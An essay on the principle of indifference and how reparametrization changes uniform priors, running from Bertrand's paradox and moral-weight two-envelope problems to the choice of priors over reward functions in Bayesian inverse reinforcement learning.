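Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed. Shackel (2024), in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox*, explains why it is still a paradox. An event has only one probability, so the principle of indifference seems to imply that 1/3 = 1/2 = 1/4, which would make the principle false. Yet Shackel also thinks the principle has to be true, because if we have no reason to tell two events apart, it makes no sense for one to be more probable for us than the other.

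In a simpler case from van Fraassen's *Indifference*, a factory makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 cm long. A uniform prior over edge length gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm. A cube's edge is at most 1 cm exactly when its faces are at most 1 cm². Face areas go up to 4 cm², so a uniform prior over area gives the same event a probability of 1/4. These cubes also have volumes of at most 1 cm³, out of a maximum of 8 cm³, so a uniform prior over volume gives 1/8.

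### How relabelling changes a density

For a continuous quantity, a density says how much probability there is per unit of length. A uniform prior has a flat density. Suppose we relabel each possibility x with a new number y, where y always rises or always falls as x rises. Any small set of possibilities must keep its probability, whatever we call it. If the new labels stretch that set over twice the length, the density there has to halve. In general,

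density of y = density of x × |dx/dy|

where |dx/dy| is how much x changes for a small change in y, ignoring the sign.

If y is a multiple of x plus a constant, |dx/dy| is the same everywhere, so a flat density stays flat, as when switching from centimetres to inches. But volume is the cube of edge length, so a flat density of 1/2 over edge length becomes a density of 1/(6v^(2/3)) over volume v, which is 1/6 at 1 cm³ and only 1/24 at 8 cm³. An engineer who assigns a flat density to length therefore assigns a higher density to smaller volumes.

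### An exchange rate between two goods

Suppose a digital assistant plans a user's week and has to trade quiet against company. The value parameter k is the number of hours of company that are worth as much to her as one hour of quiet. The assistant knows only that k is between 1/4 and 4. It could replace two hours of company with one of quiet, which would be an improvement if k is greater than 2. How probable is it that k is greater than 2?

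If k is uniform between 1/4 and 4, the favourable range from 2 to 4 has length 2 out of 3.75, so the probability is 8/15. But the assistant could just as well have used a uniform prior over 1/k, the number of hours of quiet worth one hour of company. This also runs from 1/4 to 4, but the favourable range is now from 1/4 to 1/2, so the probability is 1/15.

The assistant could also use the weight on quiet, k/(1+k), which is quiet's share when the two goods' weights add up to 1. This weight runs from 0.2 to 0.8, and k is greater than 2 when the weight is above 2/3, so a uniform prior over the weight gives a probability of 2/9 that k is greater than 2. Finally, the assistant could use the logarithm of k, on which every doubling is a step of the same size. There are four doublings between 1/4 and 4, and one of them is from 2 to 4, so a uniform prior over the logarithm gives a probability of 1/4.

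| Uniform quantity | Density over k | Probability that k > 2 | Probability that k < 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | 4/15 | 8/15 | 1/15 |
| 1/k | 4/(15k²) | 1/15 | 8/15 |
| Weight k/(1+k) | 5/(3(1+k)²) | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| log k | 1/(k ln 16) | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Some of these priors are easier to defend than others. The assistant knows the same things about quiet as about company, so swapping their names should make no difference. It should therefore be as confident that an hour of quiet is worth more than two hours of company as that an hour of company is worth more than two hours of quiet. A uniform prior over k fails this test because it makes the first claim eight times as probable as the second, and a uniform prior over 1/k fails in the other direction. Uniform priors over the weight and over the logarithm of k both pass.

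Symmetry narrows the choice of prior but doesn't determine it. Here it requires only that the last two columns of the table match, and they can match at any value from 0 to 1/2.

### Averaging a ratio and averaging its inverse

Choosing a prior for k doesn't settle what the assistant should do, because an agent that maximizes expected value has to average over k, and the result depends on which good it uses as the unit.

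Suppose k is uniform. Under this same prior, whether the assistant swaps two hours of company for an hour of quiet depends on which of the two has its value fixed. If an hour of company always counts as 1, an hour of quiet is worth 2.125 on average, which is more than the two hours of company, so the assistant makes the swap. If an hour of quiet always counts as 1, an hour of company is worth about 0.74 on average, so the assistant would be giving up about 1.48 to get 1, and it refuses.

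A symmetric prior doesn't remove the problem. When log k is uniform, k and 1/k both average about 1.35. An hour of quiet therefore looks more valuable than an hour of company when value is measured in company, and less valuable when it is measured in quiet. Holding company's value fixed makes the stakes seem larger when k is high, and holding quiet's value fixed makes them seem larger when k is low. If the assistant instead makes the two weights add up to 1 in every case, each good has an average weight of 1/2 and they tie.

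People who compare the welfare of different species have argued about a version of this problem for years. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, traces it to a puzzle about money. You pick one of two envelopes, knowing that one holds twice as much as the other. The other envelope seems equally likely to hold half or double what you have, so the expected value of switching seems to be 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 2 = 1.25 times your amount. But you could have made the same argument for switching if you had picked the other envelope.

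Brian Tomasik, a writer on animal suffering, devised the moral version. Suppose an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, and you can help either one human or two elephants. You think it equally likely that the two species matter equally and that they matter in proportion to their neurons. Helping the elephants is then twice as good as helping the human on the first theory and half as good on the second. If you set the value of helping the human at 1 on both theories, helping the elephants has an expected value of 1.25, so you should help the elephants. If you instead set the value of helping the two elephants at 1, helping the human has an expected value of 1.25, so you should help the human.

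Tomasik thinks this problem has no solution when the theories disagree about what matters, because they have no common unit. Shiller agrees that some averages of this kind are illegitimate, but defends the Moral Weights Project, in which the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated how much welfare various farmed animals are capable of. The project gives humans a weight of 1 under every theory, so only the animals' weights vary. Shiller justifies this by arguing that we know from experience how good or bad our own feelings are. Finding out the true ratio between human and chicken suffering shouldn't change how much your migraine hurts. St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, also argues for human units, and notes that they tend to give other animals higher priority than animal units do.

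This seems a good reason when the uncertainty is about facts, such as whether brain size is a sign of how intensely an animal feels. Shiller says the project's uncertainty is mostly of this kind, because it assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. It is a weaker reason if the theories disagree about whether neurons matter in their own right, because they then also disagree about how much a *human* feeling matters. A forum post called *multiplier arguments are often flawed* illustrates the problem with an example in which hedonism has a probability of one half. If hedonism is true, work on animal welfare does 500 times as much good as work on global health. If it is false, global health does 1,000 units of good and animal welfare does 1. Averaging the ratios makes animal welfare look about 250 times better, yet global health has the higher expected value.

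Learning a ratio also doesn't tell you which side of it to revise. Shiller imagines an oracle who reveals that a donation to a tuberculosis charity does ten times as much good as one to a lead-removal charity, when you had thought it did five times as much. You could raise your estimate of the first charity, lower your estimate of the second, or do some of each. The assistant is in a similar position when it learns about k. It has no reason to treat the value of either quiet or company to this person as fixed, the way Shiller treats the value of human pain.

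### Invariance and the well-posed problem

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that most writers had given up on Bertrand's question too early. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, imagines tossing a long straw onto a circle drawn on the floor. The question doesn't specify the circle's size, its exact position or the direction the observer is facing, so if it has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on them. Jaynes calls this being indifferent between *problems* instead of between events.

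The argument concerns how densely the chords' midpoints should fall at each distance r from the centre. The density can depend only on r, because the observer's direction doesn't matter. A smaller circle with the same centre poses the same problem, and every straw that crosses it also crosses the larger one. Jaynes shows that the density must therefore be proportional to r^(q−2) for some positive number q. This rules out the uniform endpoints that gave 1/3, but it allows both uniform distances (q = 1) and uniform midpoints (q = 2). The answer must also stay the same if the circle moves slightly, and only q = 1 has that property, which makes the probability 1/2.

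Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tested the result by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted the prediction closely. Jaynes explained the fit by arguing that someone who can barely hit the circle lacks the skill to produce different patterns on circles in slightly different places.

The same method gives a definite answer for k. If the assistant measures company in half-hours, k runs from 1/2 to 8, and the question is whether it is greater than 4. A prior that is uniform in k, 1/k or log k gives the same probability as before. A prior that is uniform in the weight doesn't, because the probability falls from 2/9 to 4/25. The change of units therefore rules out the uniform weight, and swapping the goods rules out uniform k and uniform 1/k. Of these four priors, only the one uniform in log k passes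 both tests. If a prior should pass both, the probability that k is greater than 2 in the original units is 1/4.

But it's hard to find a case where both requirements are clearly right. Quiet and company are both measured in hours, so swapping them is natural, but there is no obvious reason to measure one in hours and the other in half-hours. If the assistant were trading quiet against money, the choice between dollars and cents would be arbitrary, so a change of units shouldn't matter, but it's unclear why swapping an hour with a dollar should leave the problem unchanged.

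Van Fraassen reports where this approach succeeds and where it fails. A log-uniform prior gives consistent answers for the cubes, as long as the range excludes zero. If edges are between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that an edge is under 2 cm is 0.631. If faces are between 1 and 9 cm², the probability that a face is under 4 cm² is also 0.631. The probabilities match because squaring or cubing a quantity multiplies its logarithm by a constant, which cancels.

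Log-uniform priors give conflicting answers about mixtures. If a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each, the probability that at least half of it is water is 0.5 under a log-uniform prior over the ratio of wine to water, but 0.267 under a log-uniform prior over water's share of the total. The problem comes from the mathematician Richard von Mises, and the philosopher Peter Milne asked how the log-uniform approach applies to it. Van Fraassen counts the conflicting answers as a defeat for the approach. Converting the ratio to the share involves both adding and dividing, and no single measure is well behaved under both. Converting k to the weight k/(1+k) involves the same two operations.

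Symmetry between wine and water fixes the answer to this particular question at one half, which counts against the log-uniform share and makes the example slightly less damaging than it looks. But symmetry doesn't settle the probability that at least two thirds of the mixture is water. A uniform share and a log-uniform ratio both respect the symmetry, yet they give 0.29 and 0.34. Jaynes accepted that the method doesn't solve the wine-and-water problem. He suggested that the problem leaves so many things open that no prior can be invariant under all of them.

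It is also unclear how to decide which changes are irrelevant. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that Jaynes's method can produce every answer to Bertrand's question that the principle of indifference can. With k, the disagreement about labels could likewise become a disagreement about which transformations leave the problem unchanged. Someone who thinks adding a constant to k does so gets a uniform prior over k and an answer of 8/15, while someone who thinks multiplying k by a constant does so gets a uniform prior over log k and an answer of 1/4.

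Shackel adds that the geometry alone doesn't favour 1/2 over 1/3. Bertrand got 1/3 from the chords that share one endpoint and 1/2 from the chords perpendicular to one diameter, then appealed to the circle's symmetry to cover the rest. Shackel has shown that this step can be made rigorous for both answers. The choice between them then depends on Jaynes's requirement about moving the circle, which is reasonable for straws on a floor but isn't part of the idea of a chord. Uniform midpoints seem worse to Shackel because the centre of the circle is the midpoint of infinitely many diameters, yet this method counts it as a single point. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, read the paradox as a proof that uniform probabilities don't generally stay uniform after relabelling, and on that reading we should expect the four answers for k.

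Jaynes could test his solution by tossing straws, but there is no comparable experiment for the moral weight of an elephant. The assistant's designers could do something roughly similar by asking a few thousand people how they trade quiet against company and using the spread of answers as the prior. That would rely on evidence about people, though, and the principle of indifference was supposed to work without any evidence. Statisticians can also use Jeffreys priors, which don't depend on the parametrization but do depend on a model of the data.

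### When the evidence doesn't compare

Perhaps the principle of indifference is correct, and the mistake lies in assuming that the possibilities are equally supported. *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* (Gallow 2023) separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that if your evidence supports two propositions equally, you should be equally confident in them. The second is that, before you have evidence, all the most detailed possibilities you can describe are equally supported. Gallow points out that some defenders of indifference, including Keynes and Roger White, accept only the first claim.

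White uses this to defend the principle. For k, the argument would go as follows. If the range of k is halved at 17/8, the evidence seems to support the upper half (T) and the lower half equally. If the range of 1/k is divided into 17 equal intervals, T is one of them, and the evidence seems to support all 17 equally. Any other interval, such as the next one, where k is between about 1.45 and 2.125, then has the same support as T. But T has the same support as the lower half of k's range, which consists of that interval and the 15 others. So one interval has as much support as 16 intervals that include it.

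This result can't be right, and the argument so far hasn't used probabilities. White concludes that at least one of the judgments of equal support was false, so the error doesn't come from the principle of indifference. That may be an adequate defence of the principle, but it doesn't help the assistant. White would recommend equal credences for whichever possibilities really have equal support, but the argument doesn't identify the false judgment, so the assistant can't tell which possibilities those are. *Impermissive Bayesianism* argues that White's defence fails.

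White's argument also assumes that two claims have equal support if neither has more than the other, but their support might instead be incomparable. A novel and a bridge can both be impressive without either being more impressive or the two being equally impressive, and a slight improvement to the bridge wouldn't make it more impressive than the novel. Incomparability, unlike equality, isn't transitive, so the absurd conclusion doesn't follow if T and the other claims are incomparable.

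Eva builds a version of the principle on this idea, using only comparisons, such as "I am more confident in p than in q", and no numbers. Eva first considers a rule that tells an agent without evidence to be *equally* confident in every cell of every partition. This rule is consistent, and *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton 2008) represents complete ignorance in much the same way. Such a state of belief isn't a probability distribution, and it gives the same degree of belief to an outcome and to any part of it.

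Eva thinks this is terrible advice because the agent would be as confident that the area of a cube's face is between 1 and 2 square feet as that it is between 1 and 4. If the agent had a bet that pays a million dollars if the area is between 1 and 2, it wouldn't pay a cent to exchange it for a bet that pays the same amount if the area is between 1 and 4. Similarly, the assistant wouldn't pay a cent to exchange a bet on one interval of length 1/k for a bet on sixteen such intervals.

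Under Eva's own version, the agent should make no comparison between the cells. Eva adds the condition that if you are at least as confident in p as in q, you should be at least as confident that q is false as that p is false. With this condition, Eva proves that an agent with no relevant evidence can have only one ordering, in which it is more confident in one claim than in another exactly when logic requires it. The assistant is therefore more confident that k is greater than 1 than that k is greater than 2, because the second claim implies the first. It has no view on whether k is more likely to be above or below 2.

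This escapes the paradox, but an assistant with no view can't compare the expected values of its options. It has to learn something first, which takes more than the ordering alone. Suppose it sees her cancel a two-hour dinner to get an hour to herself. Under Eva's rule for learning, this makes the assistant more confident that k is above 2 than that it is below, but only if it already thought "k is above 2 and she cancels" more plausible than "k is below 2 and she cancels". That judgment sounds reasonable, but logic doesn't require it. Eva expects defenders of imprecise credences, which represent ignorance by a range of probabilities, to call the extra structure a kind of cheating.

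### More than one reasonable answer

Perhaps we shouldn't expect the principle to yield a single number. In *How to be indifferent*, Sebastian Liu defends the principle with two guides, one for permissivists, who think a body of evidence sometimes allows more than one fully rational set of credences, and one for impermissivists, who think it always determines exactly one. Liu argues that clashes between partitions are an instance of a general challenge both sides already face, so they can respond in ways they already accept.

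A permissivist could then say that 2/9 and 1/4 are both reasonable probabilities for k being above 2, and let the designers choose. An impermissivist would say that at most one is right, even if it is hard to work out which. The permissivist's answer is less satisfying for a company that ships the assistant to a million homes than for a philosopher, because the choice between two reasonable priors would affect what all those assistants do.

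Shackel's book *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* instead uses a more general principle about evidence to restrict where the principle of indifference applies, and presents this as in the spirit of Bertrand's own response. If k falls outside the permitted area, the principle of indifference doesn't give a probability for k, and the designers have to find a prior another way.

### Quantities that explain other quantities

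Someone who wants a single probability could argue that some parameters are better than others. Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, offers a partial solution based on explanatory priority. Roughly, we should spread probability evenly over the quantities that explain the others. If the cube factory cuts its cubes to a length chosen on a dial, length explains volume, so we should spread probability evenly over length. If it pours a chosen amount of molten iron into an adjustable mould, volume explains length, so we should spread probability evenly over volume.

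The answer for k therefore depends on how a person's values work. Suppose she has a fixed amount of concern and divides it between quiet and company. The weight then explains the exchange rate, and a uniform weight gives 2/9. Suppose instead that she has separate levels of concern for quiet and for company, and k is the first divided by the second. If the levels are independent and each is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that k is above 2, given that it is between 1/4 and 4, is 1/6. Swapping the goods doesn't change this prior either, so 1/6 is another answer from a symmetric prior, along with 2/9 and 1/4.

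This is probably the most useful reply for someone building the assistant, because it turns a question about labels into one that psychologists could study. But it requires the designers to know how this person's values arise, and the assistant has a prior over k because nobody knows what those values are. The same choices may fit a fixed amount of concern and two separate levels equally well. For moral weights, it also isn't clear that anything explains the exchange rate between a human and an elephant in the way that a dial explains the size of a cube.

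Other philosophers favour *natural* properties. On this idea, which David Lewis popularized, some ways of grouping things reflect real similarities and others are artificial. Length and volume both look natural, so naturalness may not help with the cubes. It might help more with k if similarity can be measured. If people find the difference between "worth the same" and "worth twice as much" about as big as the difference between "worth twice as much" and "worth four times as much", then equal steps in similarity are equal steps in log k, and the probability is 1/4. But it is hard to see why how people perceive differences between exchange rates should be evidence about which rate is correct.

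## Reward functions and the behaviour they produce

The digital assistant was uncertain about only one number, the exchange rate between quiet and company, but a reward function can contain thousands of unknown numbers. A designer who wants a uniform prior over reward functions has to choose a parametrization for all of these numbers at once. Because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, the designer also has to decide whether to spread probability evenly over reward functions or over behaviours.

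### Rewards that lead to the same choices

Like doubling, multiplying every reward by any other positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, and adding a constant to every reward usually does too. A less obvious change with the same property is *potential-based shaping*. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adjusts the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′:

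new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for every step it has to wait.

Suppose a robot starts in a hall with potential 0, the kitchen has potential 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The robot then receives a bonus of 9 for entering the kitchen, a penalty of 1 for each step it stays there, and a penalty of 10 for returning to the hall. If it enters and stays forever, the penalties add up to 9 after discounting and cancel the bonus. If it enters and leaves on the next step, the penalty of 10 is discounted to 9, which also cancels the bonus.

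*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general argument. Along any path, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, leaving only the starting state's potential and a final term that shrinks towards zero. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount, whatever the environment's dynamics. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, this preserves the order of all the policies, including which is best. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping, equivalent to giving every state the same potential. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the shaping result in 1999, along with a converse. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states it, no other adjustment to the rewards for moves, apart from rescaling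 and adding constants, is guaranteed to preserve the best policies without further assumptions about the environment or the rewards.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that, in tasks that end, the potential has to be zero in every final state. Otherwise the agent could collect a bonus and finish before a later deduction cancels it. Adding a constant to every reward can also change behaviour in these tasks, because the agent stops receiving the constant when the task ends. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a small grid where an expert heads for a corner that ends the task. The expert might do this because the corner is rewarding, or because the other squares are unpleasant and the corner is a way out. Adding a large enough constant to every reward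 would make the expert prefer to stay on the grid.

For most purposes, a reward function and its shaped version are clones. Shaping changes the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it doesn't affect choice probabilities in the usual Bayesian model, where the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value. It also doesn't affect the behaviour of an agent that plans with the average of its candidate reward functions, because shaping one candidate only shapes the average.

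Rescaling rewards, by contrast, can change how often a person who chooses in this way picks each option. If tea is worth 1 more than coffee to them and the model's sensitivity parameter is 1, they pick tea 73% of the time. If all their rewards double, they pick it 88% of the time. The doubled reward function also counts for twice as much in an average, and Gustafsson's amplified utilitarianism gains weight in the same way. So a reward function and its double have the same best policy, but they aren't clones for an agent that learns from imperfect choices or averages over candidate reward functions.

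Shaped and unshaped rewards can also produce different behaviour after a change of environment, if the designers attach rewards to actions instead of to moves between places. Suppose the kitchen is behind the left door, and the designers write its bonus of 9 as a reward for choosing that door. If a builder then swaps the kitchen with a storeroom whose potential is 0, the robot still gets 9 for going left, and nothing cancels it. By Gustafsson and Torpman's criterion, the shaped and unshaped rewards are the same hypothesis only if the agent is sure that nobody will swap the rooms.

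### Squares, circles and diamonds

A flat density over all possible rewards doesn't have a finite total, so designers restrict the rewards to a bounded set. The shape of that set affects the prior.

Suppose a person's reward is w₁ times their hours of quiet plus w₂ times their hours of company, where either weight can be negative. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, so only the direction of the point (w₁, w₂) from the origin matters. Directions along an axis represent people who care about only quiet or only company. Diagonal directions represent people for whom an hour of quiet matters as much as an hour of company, whether they like or dislike each one.

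The obvious uniform prior lets each of the two weights range from −1 to 1, so the possible pairs form a square. The square's corners are √2 times as far from its centre as the middles of its sides, and the area of a thin wedge is proportional to its length squared, so diagonal directions get twice the probability density of axis directions. A person's weights have a 42% chance of pointing within 15 degrees of a diagonal and a 27% chance of pointing within 15 degrees of an axis. If the prior is uniform over a circle instead, both chances are 33%.

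This changes the answer to the assistant's earlier question. If both weights are positive and the exchange rate k is between 1/4 and 4, the probability that k is greater than 2 is 1/6 (about 0.17) under a uniform prior on the square and about 0.20 under a uniform prior on the circle.

The difference grows quickly with the number of features. With n features, a cube's corners are √n times as far from its centre as the middles of its faces are, so their directions get (√n)ⁿ times the density, or about 5 times for three features and 100,000 times for ten. A uniform prior on ten weights therefore makes people who care about only one feature far less probable than people who care about all ten equally, though its designer may think it assumes nothing.

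A uniform prior over the unit ball, the circle's equivalent in higher dimensions, gives every direction the same density. So does a prior that gives each weight an independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and the same spread. Under a Laplacian prior, the density falls exponentially with each weight's distance from zero. With two features, this prior has diamond-shaped contours and gives axis directions twice the density of diagonal ones, the reverse of a uniform prior over the square.

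But the circle is neutral only after someone has fixed the units. A designer who measures company in half-hours before drawing the circle gets a different prior from one who measures it in hours.

### Four exits behind two doors

Suppose someone is in a hall with two doors. The first leads to one exit, and the second leads to a room with three exits. All four exits are the same number of steps away, and only the exits have rewards, which are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each exit is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the second door is optimal with probability 3/4, whether the distribution is uniform, Gaussian or any other continuous distribution.

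The probability can instead be spread evenly over policies. A deterministic policy specifies one door in the hall and one exit in the room, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 policies. Three use the first door and three use the second, so the second door is optimal with probability 1/2.

These two priors respond differently to changes in the building:

| Floor plan | Equal weight on rewards | Equal weight on policies |
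|---|---|---|
| One exit behind door 1, three behind door 2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| A fourth exit behind door 2 | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| Two exits behind door 1, three behind door 2 | 3/5 | 1/2 |
| Door 2 replaced by three doors, one for each exit | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The numbers are the probability that the best choice is door 2 or one of the doors that replace it. In the last row, the person can reach the same four exits as in the first row just as easily, but the probability under the policy prior rises from 1/2 to 3/4. With the original floor plan, the policy prior makes the lone exit three times as likely to be the person's destination as any other exit. It is hard to see why someone's favourite exit should depend on how the doors are grouped.

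The reward prior also has a problem, because it depends on how the robot's map divides places into states. Suppose door 1 leads to one wide exit, which the map stores as two states. Giving the two halves independent rewards changes the probability to the value in the third row of the table. If the designer knows that the two halves are one place and gives them the same reward, the probability goes back to 3/4.

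"Equal weight on behaviour" is ambiguous as well. The three policies that use door 1 differ only in what the person would do in a room they never enter. If we instead count the routes the person could take, there are four, and three use door 2. Theorems about why optimal agents tend to keep their options open also rely on counts like these.

### The cube's hidden preferences

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study an agent that watches an expert in one environment and then has to act in another. Many reward functions fit what the expert did, and they can lead to different behaviour in the new environment. They consider it too optimistic to pick any reward that fits and too conservative to guard against the worst one. They prefer to average over the rewards that fit, which requires a prior.

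The most popular prior is uniform over a cube, with every reward between fixed limits, here −1 and 1. Ramachandran and Amir suggested it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) for a designer who is "completely agnostic". Lazzati and Metelli show that this prior favours some policies over others.

Lazzati and Metelli give an example with two states, which we can imagine as a study and a garden. In the study, a person can read, which keeps them there, or leave for the garden. In the garden, they can dig or sit, but they can't return to the study. If the person is extremely patient, the reward for the single step of leaving hardly matters. The policy "read, but dig if you are ever in the garden" is then optimal only if reading is at least as rewarding as digging and digging is at least as rewarding as sitting. Three independent rewards fall in that order with probability 1/6, which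 Lazzati and Metelli calculate as a volume of 8/3 out of the cube's 16. Equal shares for the four policies would be 1/4 each.

The same reasoning gives 1/6 to reading with sitting as the fallback, and 1/3 to each policy that leaves. As in the exits example, reading is usually not the best option because it has to be better than both alternatives.

The result can be more extreme when rewards depend only on the state, as they do in Ramachandran and Amir's model. Suppose a person in one of two rooms can either stay or switch to the other. Switching every time is optimal only if the two rooms are exactly equally good, which has probability zero. This seems reasonable here, although Lazzati and Metelli count it as a bias too. We shouldn't expect someone who cares only about which room they are in to keep walking back and forth.

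A uniform prior over the cube also gives more weight to indecisive behaviour. Suppose a person in a single state chooses between two actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with value. The probabilities then depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Inside the square from −1 to 1, the points where the rewards are equal form the full diagonal, and the points with any other fixed difference form a shorter line. In Lazzati and Metelli's units, an even split gets a weight of 2, while a split of one third to two thirds gets 2 − ln 2, or about 1.31.

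For an expert who always acts optimally, these biases average out when the transition probabilities come from a uniform distribution, so every deterministic policy has the same expected weight. This does little to help a designer whose robot will work in one particular building, and the result doesn't extend to experts who choose probabilistically.

### Giving every policy the same weight

Lazzati and Metelli replace the cube with a set that gives policies equal weight. For an expert who acts optimally, they start from the fact that any reward function can be written as

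R(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (average V of the next state) + A(s, a)

V(s), the value of state s, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from s if it acts optimally. A(s, a) is the *advantage* of action a, which measures how far a falls short of the best action. It is zero for the best action and negative for the others. The first two terms are a form of shaping, so only the advantages affect what is optimal in this environment.

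Instead of bounding the rewards, the new prior bounds the values and advantages, then spreads probability evenly over all the reward functions that qualify. The advantages can go no lower than −C₂. The values have to lie between −C₁k and C₁k, where k depends on which policy is optimal:

k = |det(I − γP)|^(−1/S)

Here S is the number of states, and P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under that policy. The determinant measures how much volumes shrink or stretch when we convert values into rewards.

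The reason for k becomes clear when we add up the volume for one policy. The allowed values fill a box with a side of 2C₁k for each state. If there are m actions per state, the allowed advantages fill a box with a side of C₂ for each of the S(m − 1) actions that aren't optimal. Converting to rewards multiplies the total volume by the determinant, which is k^(−S), so k cancels:

volume = (2C₁)^S × C₂^(S(m−1))

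This is the same for every deterministic policy. In the study and garden, with γ = 0.9, k is 10 for the policies that stay and read and about 3.2 for the policies that leave. The prior therefore offsets the cube's bias against reading by allowing values about three times as large when reading is optimal. Lazzati and Metelli add in a footnote that the equality can also be proved when states have different numbers of actions. In the exits example, each of the six policies would then have probability 1/6, and each door 1/2.

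One attraction of the new prior is that the average of all the rewards that fit the expert has a simple formula. For an expert who always acts optimally, the average reward, after rescaling, is 1 for the action the expert takes in each state they visit and 0 for the other actions there. In states the expert never visits, every action gets 1/m. For an expert who chooses probabilistically and visits every state, the average is

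log(probability of the action / probability of the expert's most likely action)

If someone makes tea on 80% of mornings and coffee on 20%, tea gets a reward of 0 and coffee gets about −1.39. With the cube, a designer generally has to estimate the average from samples.

### What equal policies give up

These average rewards mostly lead the agent to repeat what the expert did. Lazzati and Metelli tested them in 10-by-10 grids where the new environment reversed every arrow action, so that pressing left moved the agent right. The resulting policies closely resembled ones built to replay the expert's actions.

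They also prove a stronger result for cases where an expert who chooses probabilistically visits every state and the new environment has no extra constraints. Planning with the average reward then produces the policies that were optimal in the *old* environment, however much the environment has changed. For example, a robot that watched someone go through the left door to reach the kitchen would keep choosing the left door after a builder swapped the rooms.

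This happens because the limits on V are symmetric around zero, so the values cancel in the average and only the advantages remain. This loses nothing in the old environment, where the V terms are only reward shaping. In a new environment, the V terms are more than shaping, and they contain the information about which places are worth reaching. Ramachandran and Amir's state-only rewards build in the assumption that people choose doors for what is behind them. That assumption makes some policies much more probable than others, but it also lets a robot find the kitchen after the move.

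The prior also depends on the environment and on the assumed model of behaviour. Two robots watching the same person in different houses would start with different priors over what that person wants, which is odd if the prior is supposed to be a belief about the person. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge this. They describe the distribution as a mathematical tool for choosing a policy that is neither too optimistic nor too conservative, and say they do not assume that the expert's reward comes from it.

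Even the equal weights can disappear in a new environment. In one example, one state has two actions and a second state has one. In the old environment, every action leaves the agent where it is, and the prior gives each action in the first state a probability of 1/2 of being optimal. In the new environment, the second action in the first state leads to the second state. If C₁ and C₂ are both 1 and the agent is extremely patient, the probability that the first action is optimal there is 19/48, or about 0.40. This probability falls to 1/3 if C₂ is 2, and approaches 1/4 as C₂ grows. The designer chose C₂ only to keep the set finite, but it affects what the agent expects people to want.

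When experts choose probabilistically, there is a continuous range of policies, and the parametrization problem returns. With one state and two actions, the new prior is uniform over the logarithm of the odds of choosing the first action. It therefore assigns twice as much probability to the expert choosing this action 80–90% of the time as to the expert choosing it 50–60% of the time. A prior uniform over the choice probability itself would give both ranges equal probability.

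### The priors researchers use

By default, Ramachandran and Amir treat the rewards of different states as independent draws from one distribution, citing the principle of maximum entropy. They let the choice of distribution depend on the problem, so the cube is only one option. If the designer doesn't want to limit the rewards, they suggest trying a flat density over all real numbers, even though its total is infinite. If most states probably have negligible rewards, they recommend a Gaussian or Laplacian prior.

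For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and most states have low ones, they suggest a Beta distribution that peaks at both ends of the range. But the density they give is symmetric, so it makes high rewards as common as low ones. About 20% of states would have rewards in the top tenth of the range. To represent a world with only a few goals, a designer would need a version skewed towards low rewards.

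Later researchers often kept the uniform prior. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists several of the 2007 options, then assumes a uniform prior. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also uses one, while noting that other priors could add knowledge about the task or the demonstrator. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) gives equal probability to every combination of weights from a discrete list, except those in which all the weights are the same, which get zero. When the designers already know which terrains a person prefers, it uses a Dirichlet prior, a distribution over weights that add up to 1.

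Gaussian priors are the main alternative. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (2014) justifies them as a straightforward way to represent uncertainty around a best guess that also makes the calculations tractable. A Gaussian with equal spreads and a best guess of zero also treats all directions alike, unlike a uniform prior over a cube, although neither of the paper's reasons is about neutrality.

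Some priors also drop the assumption that rewards are independent. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used an Ising prior, which physicists developed for magnets and which links the rewards of neighbouring states. If a player already has the treasure, for example, it makes no difference whether the door is locked, so the locked and unlocked states should have similar rewards. Bajgar and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which makes rewards more strongly correlated the more similar two states are. They chose the length scale, which sets how similar the states have to be, by hand, using 0.2 for two pendulum tasks and 0.03 for a simulated moon landing. With a prior like this, storing a wide exit as two neighbouring states would hardly change anything, because both halves would have almost the same reward. Instead of deciding whether to count the exit as one state or two, the designer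 has to decide how quickly the correlation falls as states become less similar.

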